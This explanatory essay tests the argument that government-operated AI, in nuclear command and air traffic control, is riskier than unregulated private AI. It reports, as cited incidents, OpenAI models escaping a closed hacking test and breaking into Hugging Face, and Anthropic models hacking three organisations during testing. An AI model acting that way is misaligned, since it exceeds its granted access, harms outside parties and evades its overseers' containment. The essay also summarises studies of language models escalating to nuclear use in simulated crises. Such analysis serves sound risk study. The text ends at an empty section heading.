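# Whether unregulated private AI could cause serious harm compared with government-built AI deployed at scale

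## The claim and the premises it rests on

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance disagree about whose AI is the most dangerous. Many of the best-known warnings concern private laboratories and call on governments to restrain them. A contrary argument, which draws on libertarian and free-market writing, holds that the state is the greater danger. A privately built AI that goes rogue does limited harm, the argument goes, because it has few connections to anything that matters, whereas the failure of an AI that a government has put into nuclear command, air traffic control or economic planning can harm a whole country or the world. No single author appears to have set out the whole argument, so the numbered version below is reconstructed from people who each hold part of it.

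Two examples from 2026 show the contrast. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the company was measuring the models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way to the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get help with the test problem. Hugging Face had described the intrusion a week before OpenAI's disclosure, and its co-founder said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

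The other example is still only a possibility. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, an article from a branch of the US Space Force, sorts military AI into three tiers. For the most specialised tier, it describes a hypothetical application that helps a missile warning unit tell at once what type of missile it is tracking. Missile warning is part of *nuclear command and control*, which comprises the people, sensors, procedures and communications a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises the strategic mission of missile warning as early warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Present systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and AI could improve how they process and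 verify information. The output of a model in that position would go, by design, to people whose job is to judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, so the model would not need to break out of anything to reach them.

### Reach, builders and operators

The two cases differ first in *reach*, the people, machines and institutions that an AI system's actions can affect. *Granted access* is reach a system has because its owner or a customer connected it to something. *Acquired access* is reach it gains without permission, for example by intrusion, payment or persuasion. OpenAI's models had little granted access during the test and acquired the rest of their reach. The missile-warning application would have granted access from the first day, because a military would have connected it.

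They also differ in who runs the system, which is separate from who built it. *Government-built AI* is AI that a state develops, or that someone else develops to the state's specification. *Government-operated AI* is AI that a state runs, whoever built it. In the United States, the government often operates AI that isn't government-built. Space Systems Command notes that a small number of large technology companies develop most general-purpose models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that the military's more specialised tools are often versions of these models trained further on specialised data. Andreen (2025), in *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, an essay for the libertarian Mises Institute, reports that Palantir provides analytics software to US agencies, that Anthropic works with Palantir and Amazon to give intelligence and defence agencies access to its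 models, and that Meta also offers its models to the government.

Such arrangements can lead to disputes, such as the one between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which a commentary in Asia Times interprets as a conflict between two kinds of institution, the nation-state and the corporation. The line between state and private AI is even less clear in China. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier describes the giant companies that lead Chinese AI as nominally private but widely considered an extension of the state.

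The argument depends on who put the model into use, so it mainly concerns government-operated AI, and it covers government-built AI only so far as the state also runs it. If a company's model misreads a sensor track in a military warning centre, the damage can spread as far as it does because a state placed the model there. Shared suppliers make this distinction less clear. If several agencies and firms use one company's model, a single defect could cause a *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. Such a failure would start in a private product and do part of its damage through the state.

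*Unregulated private AI* means AI built by a company, group or individual with no AI-specific legal duties before release. Ordinary liability may still apply, since an injured customer can sue over a defective product whether or not it uses AI. The line between AI-specific and ordinary law is not always clear. US proposals to override state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds very little agreement among experts about what that phrase covers.

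The largest American developers are no longer clearly unregulated. Fatimah reports that President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems in June 2026, that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that Anthropic had to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos models over security concerns. "Unregulated" describes a small firm, or a person running a downloaded model, better than the leading laboratories.

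### Accident, rebellion and obedience

An AI system with a given reach can do harm in at least three ways, and the argument tends to slide between them.

One is an accident, in which the missile application misidentifies a satellite launch as an attack and an officer believes it. The error doesn't require the system to have any goals.

A *rogue AI*, by contrast, pursues ends that its operators did not intend and do not control. The OpenAI incident fits this definition, although OpenAI had set the final goal of solving a test problem and the models arrived only at the intermediate goal of breaking into another company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among others, worries about much worse cases. His *How Rogue AIs may Arise* ties the dangerous loss of control to systems that can act in the world without humans in the loop. Having a *human in the loop* means that a person must approve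 an action before the system carries it out. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens this protection.

The remaining possibility is an obedient system that does harm because someone ordered it to, as when a ministry uses software to find dissidents. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) contrasts obedience with rebellion through two film machines, HAL 9000, which kills a spaceship's crew by following its mission logic, and Skynet, which turns on humanity to preserve itself. It argues that obedience has already done real damage, from financial crashes to online radicalisation. But HAL's obedience, which means carrying out a badly framed instruction to the letter, is closer to accident than to oppression. Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) distinguishes more simply between misuse by people and misalignment of the AI itself,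 and calls governments poor stewards of both.

These differences matter because the argument's most forceful example, a false alarm in nuclear command, is an accident, while most of the writing behind the argument is about machines that obey a bad government. Evidence that states abuse power does not show that their software fails badly, or the reverse.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument is:

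1. An AI system can do no more harm than its reach allows.
2. A private AI has little reach and can gain little more.
3. State systems have reach over whole populations.
4. States lack the checks that keep private failures small.

Therefore, state AI poses a different order of risk from private AI.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, so it helps the argument less than it seems to. If "reach" includes all downstream effects, a model that talks an engineer into a mistake reaches everyone the engineer's power station serves. No harm can then fall outside a model's reach, but premise 2 becomes hard to defend, because almost any system that talks to people starts long chains of effects. If "reach" covers only the machines connected to the model, premise 2 is easier to defend but premise 1 is false, because harm can spread beyond those machines. The argument has to use one meaning throughout.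 The definition above is the broad one, so premise 2 is the premise that needs support.

The argument also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, namely that at least one possible failure of a state system would use a large part of that system's reach. Premises 1 to 3 only set a low upper limit on private harm and a high one on state harm. If private harm cannot exceed 10 units and state harm cannot exceed 1,000, it does not follow that any state failure would actually do more than 10. For example, the procedures around a missile-warning model might catch every error it makes. The missing assumption is plausible for some systems and doubtful for others, and settling it requires a close look at each one.

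Premise 4, by contrast, bears on how often failures happen and how long they last. Lawsuits, lost customers and bankruptcy act on a firm after something has gone wrong, and can give it a reason to repair the fault and take more care next time. They would not stop a false missile alarm in progress, and they did not stop the break-in at Hugging Face. Premise 4 should therefore matter a great deal for a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off for years, and much less for a warning system that can fail catastrophically in a single morning.

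### A weak form and a strong form

The phrase "a different order of risk" could refer to the *worst case* or to *expected harm*. The worst case is the largest harm that one failure could do, however unlikely. Expected harm is the probability of each possible failure times its harm, summed over all possible failures.

The weak form of the argument claims only that the worst case for state AI is worse than the worst case for private AI. It needs premises 1 to 3 and the missing assumption, but not premise 4. It allows that private AI may do serious or even terrible harm, as long as the worst state failure would be worse. Premise 2 can then be weakened to the claim that private systems have less reach than the most powerful state systems. A claim about expected harm would also need probabilities, which none of the four premises provides.

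The strong form of the claim is that private AI cannot do serious harm at all. It rests only on premises 1 and 2 and needs no premise about governments. Premise 2 now has to be true of every private system, whatever its owner or customers connect it to and whatever it manages to break into, so a single counterexample would refute the strong form.

The Hugging Face incident meets only one of the two requirements for that counterexample, because a private model acquired access that nobody gave it. The other requirement is serious harm, and Fatimah describes an intrusion at one company with no wider damage. The incident therefore doesn't strictly refute the strong form of the claim, but it does refute the reassuring assumption that a rogue model would be confined to its owner's servers.

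The strong form faces a separate difficulty, which is that AI could cause serious harm without going rogue. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. This could happen even if every system worked as its owner wished and private companies owned them all.

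### Where parts of the argument appear in print

Premise 4 has the clearest advocates. *What Makes AI Dangerous?* (Bylund, 2018), an article for the Mises Institute, replies to the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which by Bylund's account ends by treating the lack of regulation as the main problem. Bylund objects that only states' militaries and groups that want to take over a state have any interest in killer robots, so the film proposes the source of the danger as the solution. He argues that companies face "the harshest regulation there is: the market", and that a company can lose all its value overnight if it loses the public's trust.

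Bylund supports this with two scandals. After the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which Facebook users' data was misused, Facebook's owners lost billions and the company immediately changed its business. After Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the US government, Bylund thinks the surveillance probably didn't change, apart from some new routines and more money to control leaks. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and Facebook survived; as Meta, it is now on Andreen's list of suppliers to the US government. The mechanism is plausible, though, because customers can leave a company but taxpayers can't stop paying for a secret programme.

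*How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (Bate, 2026), an essay for the Brownstone Institute, makes the same distinction more carefully. Under the heading "Private Risk, Public Risk", Bate writes that liability, competition, reputation and market discipline constrain firms "imperfectly, but meaningfully". These constraints do not eliminate harm, but they create feedback. Bate argues that this feedback weakens when a state acts to prevent a catastrophe, because officials can call failures necessities, push the costs onto others and cite security to justify secrecy.

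Bate's evidence is the Covid pandemic, during which, he argues, governments took extreme measures on speculative grounds and rarely admitted error. That reading of the pandemic is contested, and it bears only indirectly on AI. A bigger problem is that the essay treats the state mostly as a regulator. Bate worries that fear of AI will lead governments to impose permanent emergency control over computing and research, but he does not discuss what happens when a state runs an AI in a warning centre. He also says outright that he does not deny that powerful technologies can do real harm, so his essay does not support the strong form of the claim.

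Andreen's essay is the text closest to premise 3. He complains that experts who worry about "bad actors" always overlook the one "with the worst record of all: the state". He starts from Max Weber's definition of the state as the body that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory, and concludes that the state differs radically from the rest of society. That is a reason to think its systems can reach everyone, though he does not put it in those terms. He judges any new technology by whether it shifts power from the ruled majority to the ruling minority. He expects AI to shift power in both directions, toward the minority through surveillance and predictive policing, and toward the majority when citizens use it to read legislation and check budgets.

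The summary of the essay's audio version goes further than the essay, stating that AI is "not a threat in itself" and becomes one when the state uses it against liberty. This comes close to the strong form of the claim, but the reason given is that private parties lack the state's power to coerce. The number of systems the AI is connected to is not part of the argument. Another Mises Institute summary, of Mawhorter's *AI: "Existential Crisis" or Excuse for Cronyism?*, also denies that AI is an existential threat but calls it a tool for good or ill, which leaves room for serious private harm.

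Smith (2026), in *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule*, comes closest to arguing from reach. He writes that AI could be a great liberating tool if it stays dispersed among competing users, firms and communities, but could be the most efficient instrument of tyranny ever devised if it fuses with the state. He supports this with a list, attributed to the economist Robert Higgs, of mass deaths that states have caused, including the Armenian genocide, the famine in Ukraine and China's Great Leap Forward. The list is serious evidence of what governments can do with power over whole populations. But none of these deaths involved AI, and most resulted from deliberate policy, so the list is relevant to obedient AI systems and offers little evidence about accidents or rogue systems.

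*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) fits the argument least of the studies, although it looks the most useful. Thierer wrote it for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and asks how practical global controls on AI would be and whether efforts to address global AI risks could create different and even bigger existential risks. Much of his answer to the second question concerns surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed surveillance and preventive policing as a way to stop people from using new technology destructively. Thierer replies that such a system would not guarantee containment and would allow highly repressive control of communication and movement. He quotes Tabarrok as saying that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk".

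Thierer also warns of *risk substitution*, in which avoiding one bad outcome exposes people to another. For example, a country that gives up military AI may face a hostile state that did not. He concludes that the US government should make sure it has the same technological capabilities as its adversaries and "rogue nonstate actors". He also accepts that lethal autonomous weapons may call for some precautionary regulation. Since he wants the state to arm itself against nonstate actors, he evidently thinks they can do serious harm. But his remedy gives the state more AI, and in the four-premise argument the danger comes from the state.

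These texts cover premise 4 well and premise 3 in part, mostly in relation to oppression. None of them argues for premise 2, that a private AI has little reach and can gain little more, although both forms of the argument depend on some version of it.

Against premise 1, an objector can say that harm spreads through people and markets well beyond anything the AI itself touches. The Hugging Face break-in counts against premise 2, as does a second disclosure days later, in which Anthropic said its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Premise 3 may overstate what a state's AI can do on its own, since officials and procedures often stand between the model and the population. Against premise 4, an article in The Nation argues that the technology industry lobbies for insulation from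 the states and markets that might rein it in.

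## AI in nuclear command and control

Several groups of people stand between a model in a missile-warning centre and a nuclear launch, and how far premise 3 holds in the nuclear case depends on what they can catch. In the United States, the sequence is roughly that satellites and radars detect a launch, warning officers assess it, advisers brief the president, and the president decides. The command system then authenticates the order, networks transmit it, and crews launch the weapons. The leader's order goes down a human chain of command, whose job is to deliver a properly authorised order and to prevent a launch without one. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no known system has a button that fires missile engines.

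In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US general Jack Shanahan writes that leaders could have days or weeks to decide in some crises but only minutes under *launch on warning*, in which a country fires its missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's weapons detonate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

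### What AI does at each step

According to Lin, the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise.

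These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they differ on what counts as part of the nuclear system. Shanahan himself considered indirect integration "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

The technical work is easiest to see in the sensors. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other proposed systems would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment.

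Agahi writes that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, wants software for warning assessment. It would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Detecting a launch is much easier than deciding whether it is an attack, because that decision depends on the political and military situation as well as the data.

AI's role in advising a leader is less clear. According to Shanahan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Commercial language models already help with conventional military planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists one platform that uses them, Thunderforge, which US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe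 have piloted. Using a language model to brief a president during a nuclear crisis is still speculative.

Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued publicly that the United States needs its own version of the Soviet "dead hand" system. Lin's claim that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer is therefore slightly too strong.

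The later steps get less attention. Lin suggests that AI could help control who gets near the weapons, by flagging concerns during the continuous vetting of staff or recognising people by their walk. Using a model to judge whether a presidential order is genuine would be very different, and is also speculative. For transmission, Scharre and Depp mention using AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. Lin's examples for the weapons themselves are predicting which parts will fail and planning a cruise missile's flight path, both well before any crisis.

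### False warnings

A fault could lead to a launch in four ways: a false warning, a wrong recommendation that people accept, too little time to decide, and launch authority that leaders delegated in advance. False warnings are the best documented historically.

On 9 November 1979 a training tape ran on an operational US warning computer, and screens in several command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, but officers then checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had seen no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes.

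Lin argues that an AI assigned to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so recognising the mistake requires information from outside that data. The argument is persuasive for a model connected to the same computer as the screens. But a model with its own link to the satellites and radars might have recognised the mistake, as the officers did, because the tape did not affect the sensors.

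The alarm of 3 June 1980 began when a computer chip failed in a communications device at the North American air defence headquarters, and the device sent false counts of incoming missiles to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again showed no missiles, so the officers on duty concluded that no attack was under way. The monitoring software that Agahi describes would probably have caught this error, as would much simpler error-checking.

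On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. A modern classifier might well recognise sunlight on clouds if its training data included enough examples. But Petrov's reasoning about what a first strike would look like is harder to learn because, as AI Frontiers notes, there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war.

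In each case someone compared the warning with a second source, or with background knowledge that the warning system lacked. AI could strengthen this check by finding faults faster, but it could also weaken it if one model merges the data from every sensor into a single assessment. One flaw can then corrupt the whole assessment, and an officer who wants a second opinion may have no independent source to consult.

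### Accepting bad advice, and running out of time

Officers and leaders can also accept a wrong assessment that they could have rejected. Lin imagines a command chain in which AI handles every step from processing satellite and radar data to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, so a human is technically in the loop. But the leader has no information except what the AI supplies, and automation bias also makes people defer to it.

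Shanahan thinks this bias gets worse under stress and time pressure. He adds that leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading, for instance if an analyst in another agency had used a language model to draft part of an assessment. Outsiders could exploit this with forged recordings or tailored disinformation, and a rogue private AI might try the same. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

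Agahi illustrates the danger with an example from conventional war. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence. That the military used AI in the campaign does not establish that a model picked the school, so the case is better evidence of how quickly a military at war adopts such tools than of how often they mislead their users.

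Time pressure makes both of these paths more dangerous. AI Frontiers cites hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. They are not significantly faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they get much closer before anyone detects them, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous options that American officials considered came up in the first few days, and the officials had time to drop them.

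AI could also give leaders back some time, since Lin says it could help resolve conflicting signals faster. Whether they would use the extra minutes to think depends partly on their weapons. A country whose missiles sit in vulnerable silos has a reason to launch before they are destroyed, while one that can retaliate from hidden submarines can wait to see whether the warning was real. Lin and Shanahan worry that AI-assisted tracking could make submarines easier to find, which would bring back the pressure to launch early even if nobody had put AI into the command system.

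### Authority delegated in advance

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly settled the nuclear launch decision in advance with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the top leadership, it would automatically pass launch authority to the lower-level official operating it.

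Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic. To cause a launch, a fault would have had to produce both the signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with Moscow, and a person would still have had to act. That person would have been in a worse position than Petrov, with the same kind of doubtful warning, fewer ways to check it, and no superior to call. But the system had a defensive purpose, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Leaders who trust that guarantee have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so a system like this can lower the risk that they launch by mistake while raising the risk that a fault leads to a launch.

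Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about offensive uses. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that comes to Estonia's aid. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a devastating nuclear response. It becomes more credible if a computer will carry it out automatically, because the Russian leader no longer has to make an apparently suicidal choice.

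Experiments tested this on British members of parliament and the British public, using the Estonia scenario. Respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the underlying paper, describes a second study designed to be a harder test. In the first study, the description of the automated threat stated explicitly that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The second study, on about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, dropped that sentence because a real system might well include some kind of override.

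Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would decide in a real crisis. The participants were also told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of that, and a claim to have given up control is easy to fake. Still, the experiment points to a motive that most discussion of accidents leaves out. A government that fully understood the danger could automate a launch deliberately, because the danger makes the threat effective.

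### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have studied how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study. In each simulation, a single model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack. The study ran five models through three starting scenarios ten times each, for 150 simulations in all.

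In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, no model showed a statistically significant de-escalation over time. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action, while nuclear actions made up roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of all actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time, once with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

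*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose actions, which did not have to match their announcements. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

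In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. A side reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level but the accident rule raised it to full strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender.

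GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. If time pressure does make a model more likely to escalate, tests in calm conditions could understate the risk of relying on it in a crisis.

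*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest test, gives a very different impression. It used multiple-choice questions to test eight models instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of the answers, depending on the model.

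Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because Payne counted games in which nuclear use happened at any point, and an average game had nearly 16 turns with two players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. The rules of Payne's game may explain the rest, because escalating may be good strategy under them. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead wins outright. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose full strategic war on the same turn.

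The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured may be their most useful finding for a command system. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

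Experiments like these can reveal tendencies, such as a readiness to make nuclear threats, and compare models under identical conditions. They cannot show how likely a launch would be in a real command system, which has independent sensors, authentication procedures, officers who can refuse orders and a leader who expects to live with the result. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent. A model that a military had adapted and connected to its own data might also behave quite differently from the versions tested.

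### Would leaders give up the decision?

The strongest objection to this evidence is that the experiments put AI in a role it will never have. AI Frontiers makes this case, partly in reply to Payne, arguing that political leaders trust their own judgment and would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or follow its advice blindly. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions, because AI is good at finding moving targets in a fast conventional war, while nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets that planners picked long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from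 the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control.

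The claim that leaders cling to power while they have it is a good reply to the fear that a president will give an AI control over nuclear launches. It is weaker against the example of Perimeter, since the Soviet leadership did arrange for a launch without its own order. However, Perimeter took no power from a leader who was alive and reachable, so it does not refute the claim. The coercion strategy that worries Schwartz and Horowitz would be a clearer exception, but no state is known to have adopted it.

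The objection has little force against the other three paths, because none of them requires anyone to delegate the decision. A leader with complete personal control over the decision can still start a war by mistake if the warning is false or the briefing leaves out the option of waiting. AI Frontiers is consistent with much of this, since it goes on to argue that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misperception and speed.

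The wording of the official commitments leaves the same gap. The 2024 understanding is nonbinding and covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That promise still allows extensive use of AI to inform those decisions, provided that a person is involved somewhere in the process. Lin notes that nobody has made clear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data.

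The nuclear case supplies the assumption missing from the four-premise argument, because a false warning that a leader believed could cause harm across most of a state system's reach. It does not show how likely that is. All three historical alarms ended without a launch, which is some evidence that the human checks work, but three successes are little evidence of how likely a failure is, and one failure could be enough to cause that harm.

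None of this amounts to a case for keeping AI out entirely. Lin offers a set of conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- a similar commercial application exists;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against a clear truth;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- there is some independent way to limit the damage if it fails.

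Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets most of these conditions. Judging whether an attack is under way meets very few, because a mistake could start a nuclear war, officers have only minutes to review the judgment, and they cannot look up the enemy's intentions. Designers can do the most about separability. They could keep the existing human assessment running alongside the AI, with its own access to the sensors, so that officers on duty could still check a warning against the sensor data, as their predecessors did in 1979.

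Lin expects that governments will have to impose such limits on themselves, because he considers an international agreement on AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation and calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out independent, periodic "fail-safe" reviews of its own systems. It warns that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that engineers can adequately test a technology before a military depends on it.

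## AI in air traffic control

People can usually stop air traffic, a safeguard that nuclear warning lacks. A controller who doubts a radar screen can hold departures until someone finds the fault, whereas an officer who doubts a missile warning has only minutes to judge it. When an air traffic system shuts down, aircraft wait, which is expensive but rarely kills anyone. A wrong instruction that looks right is more dangerous because traffic keeps moving.

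### How aircraft stay apart

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that gives the route as a series of named points. Software checks the plan and sends the relevant part to each control centre on the way. Radar tracks the aircraft, mostly by querying its transponder, a radio device that replies with an identity code and altitude. Most airliners also broadcast their position, calculated from satellite signals. Each controller manages one block of airspace and typically keeps aircraft at cruising height at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict alert warns the controller if two aircraft are about to get too close.

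The last layer, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is on board the aircraft. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems less than a minute away, issues commands for one crew to climb and the other to descend. It withholds these commands close to the ground. American Airlines Flight 5342 and a US Army helicopter were about that low when they collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites that accident and later equipment failures at the region's approach-control centre. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would create a task force to improve the controllers' conflict alert.

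### Where AI comes in

Most of this machinery runs on conventional software, and some still relies on paper. Upgrades under way in 2026 include moving 17 American towers from paper slips to electronic ones, according to Travel Tomorrow. The AI is used for planning, at a level above the controllers, where software has advised people for decades. NASA, for example, developed a tool that helps control centres plan the flow of arrivals.

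The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began using an AI system called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART predicts congestion by combining about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to local facilities. Managers at those facilities can decline them.

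The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". The agency has also ruled out letting SMART take over an aircraft, in a statement that Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reproduces from Ars Technica. But planning traffic may be harder to distinguish from separating it than these statements suggest. The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) describes software from the same contract that could predict when two flights might converge and suggest new routes, which is close to what a controller does.

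SMART has done little so far. The FAA says it helped reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes each. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of up to 50,000 that the FAA coordinates nationwide, although the system covered only part of the country at the time.

Its influence will probably grow. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, says that weather, airport capacity and other data are in separate systems, so controllers often have to use several screens and spreadsheets. The new software will put all the critical data on one platform. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports doubts that technology built for airline dispatchers can work at this scale. If it can, efficiency will improve, but as in missile warning, a manager who wants to check a recommendation may have only the data that produced it to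 check it against.

Europe is moving in a similar direction. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, has used machine learning at its Maastricht centre to predict flight paths. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems to later guidance. The European plan for modernising air traffic management aims for a highly automated system by 2045, so the current division of work between people and machines is not meant to be permanent.

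### When the system stops

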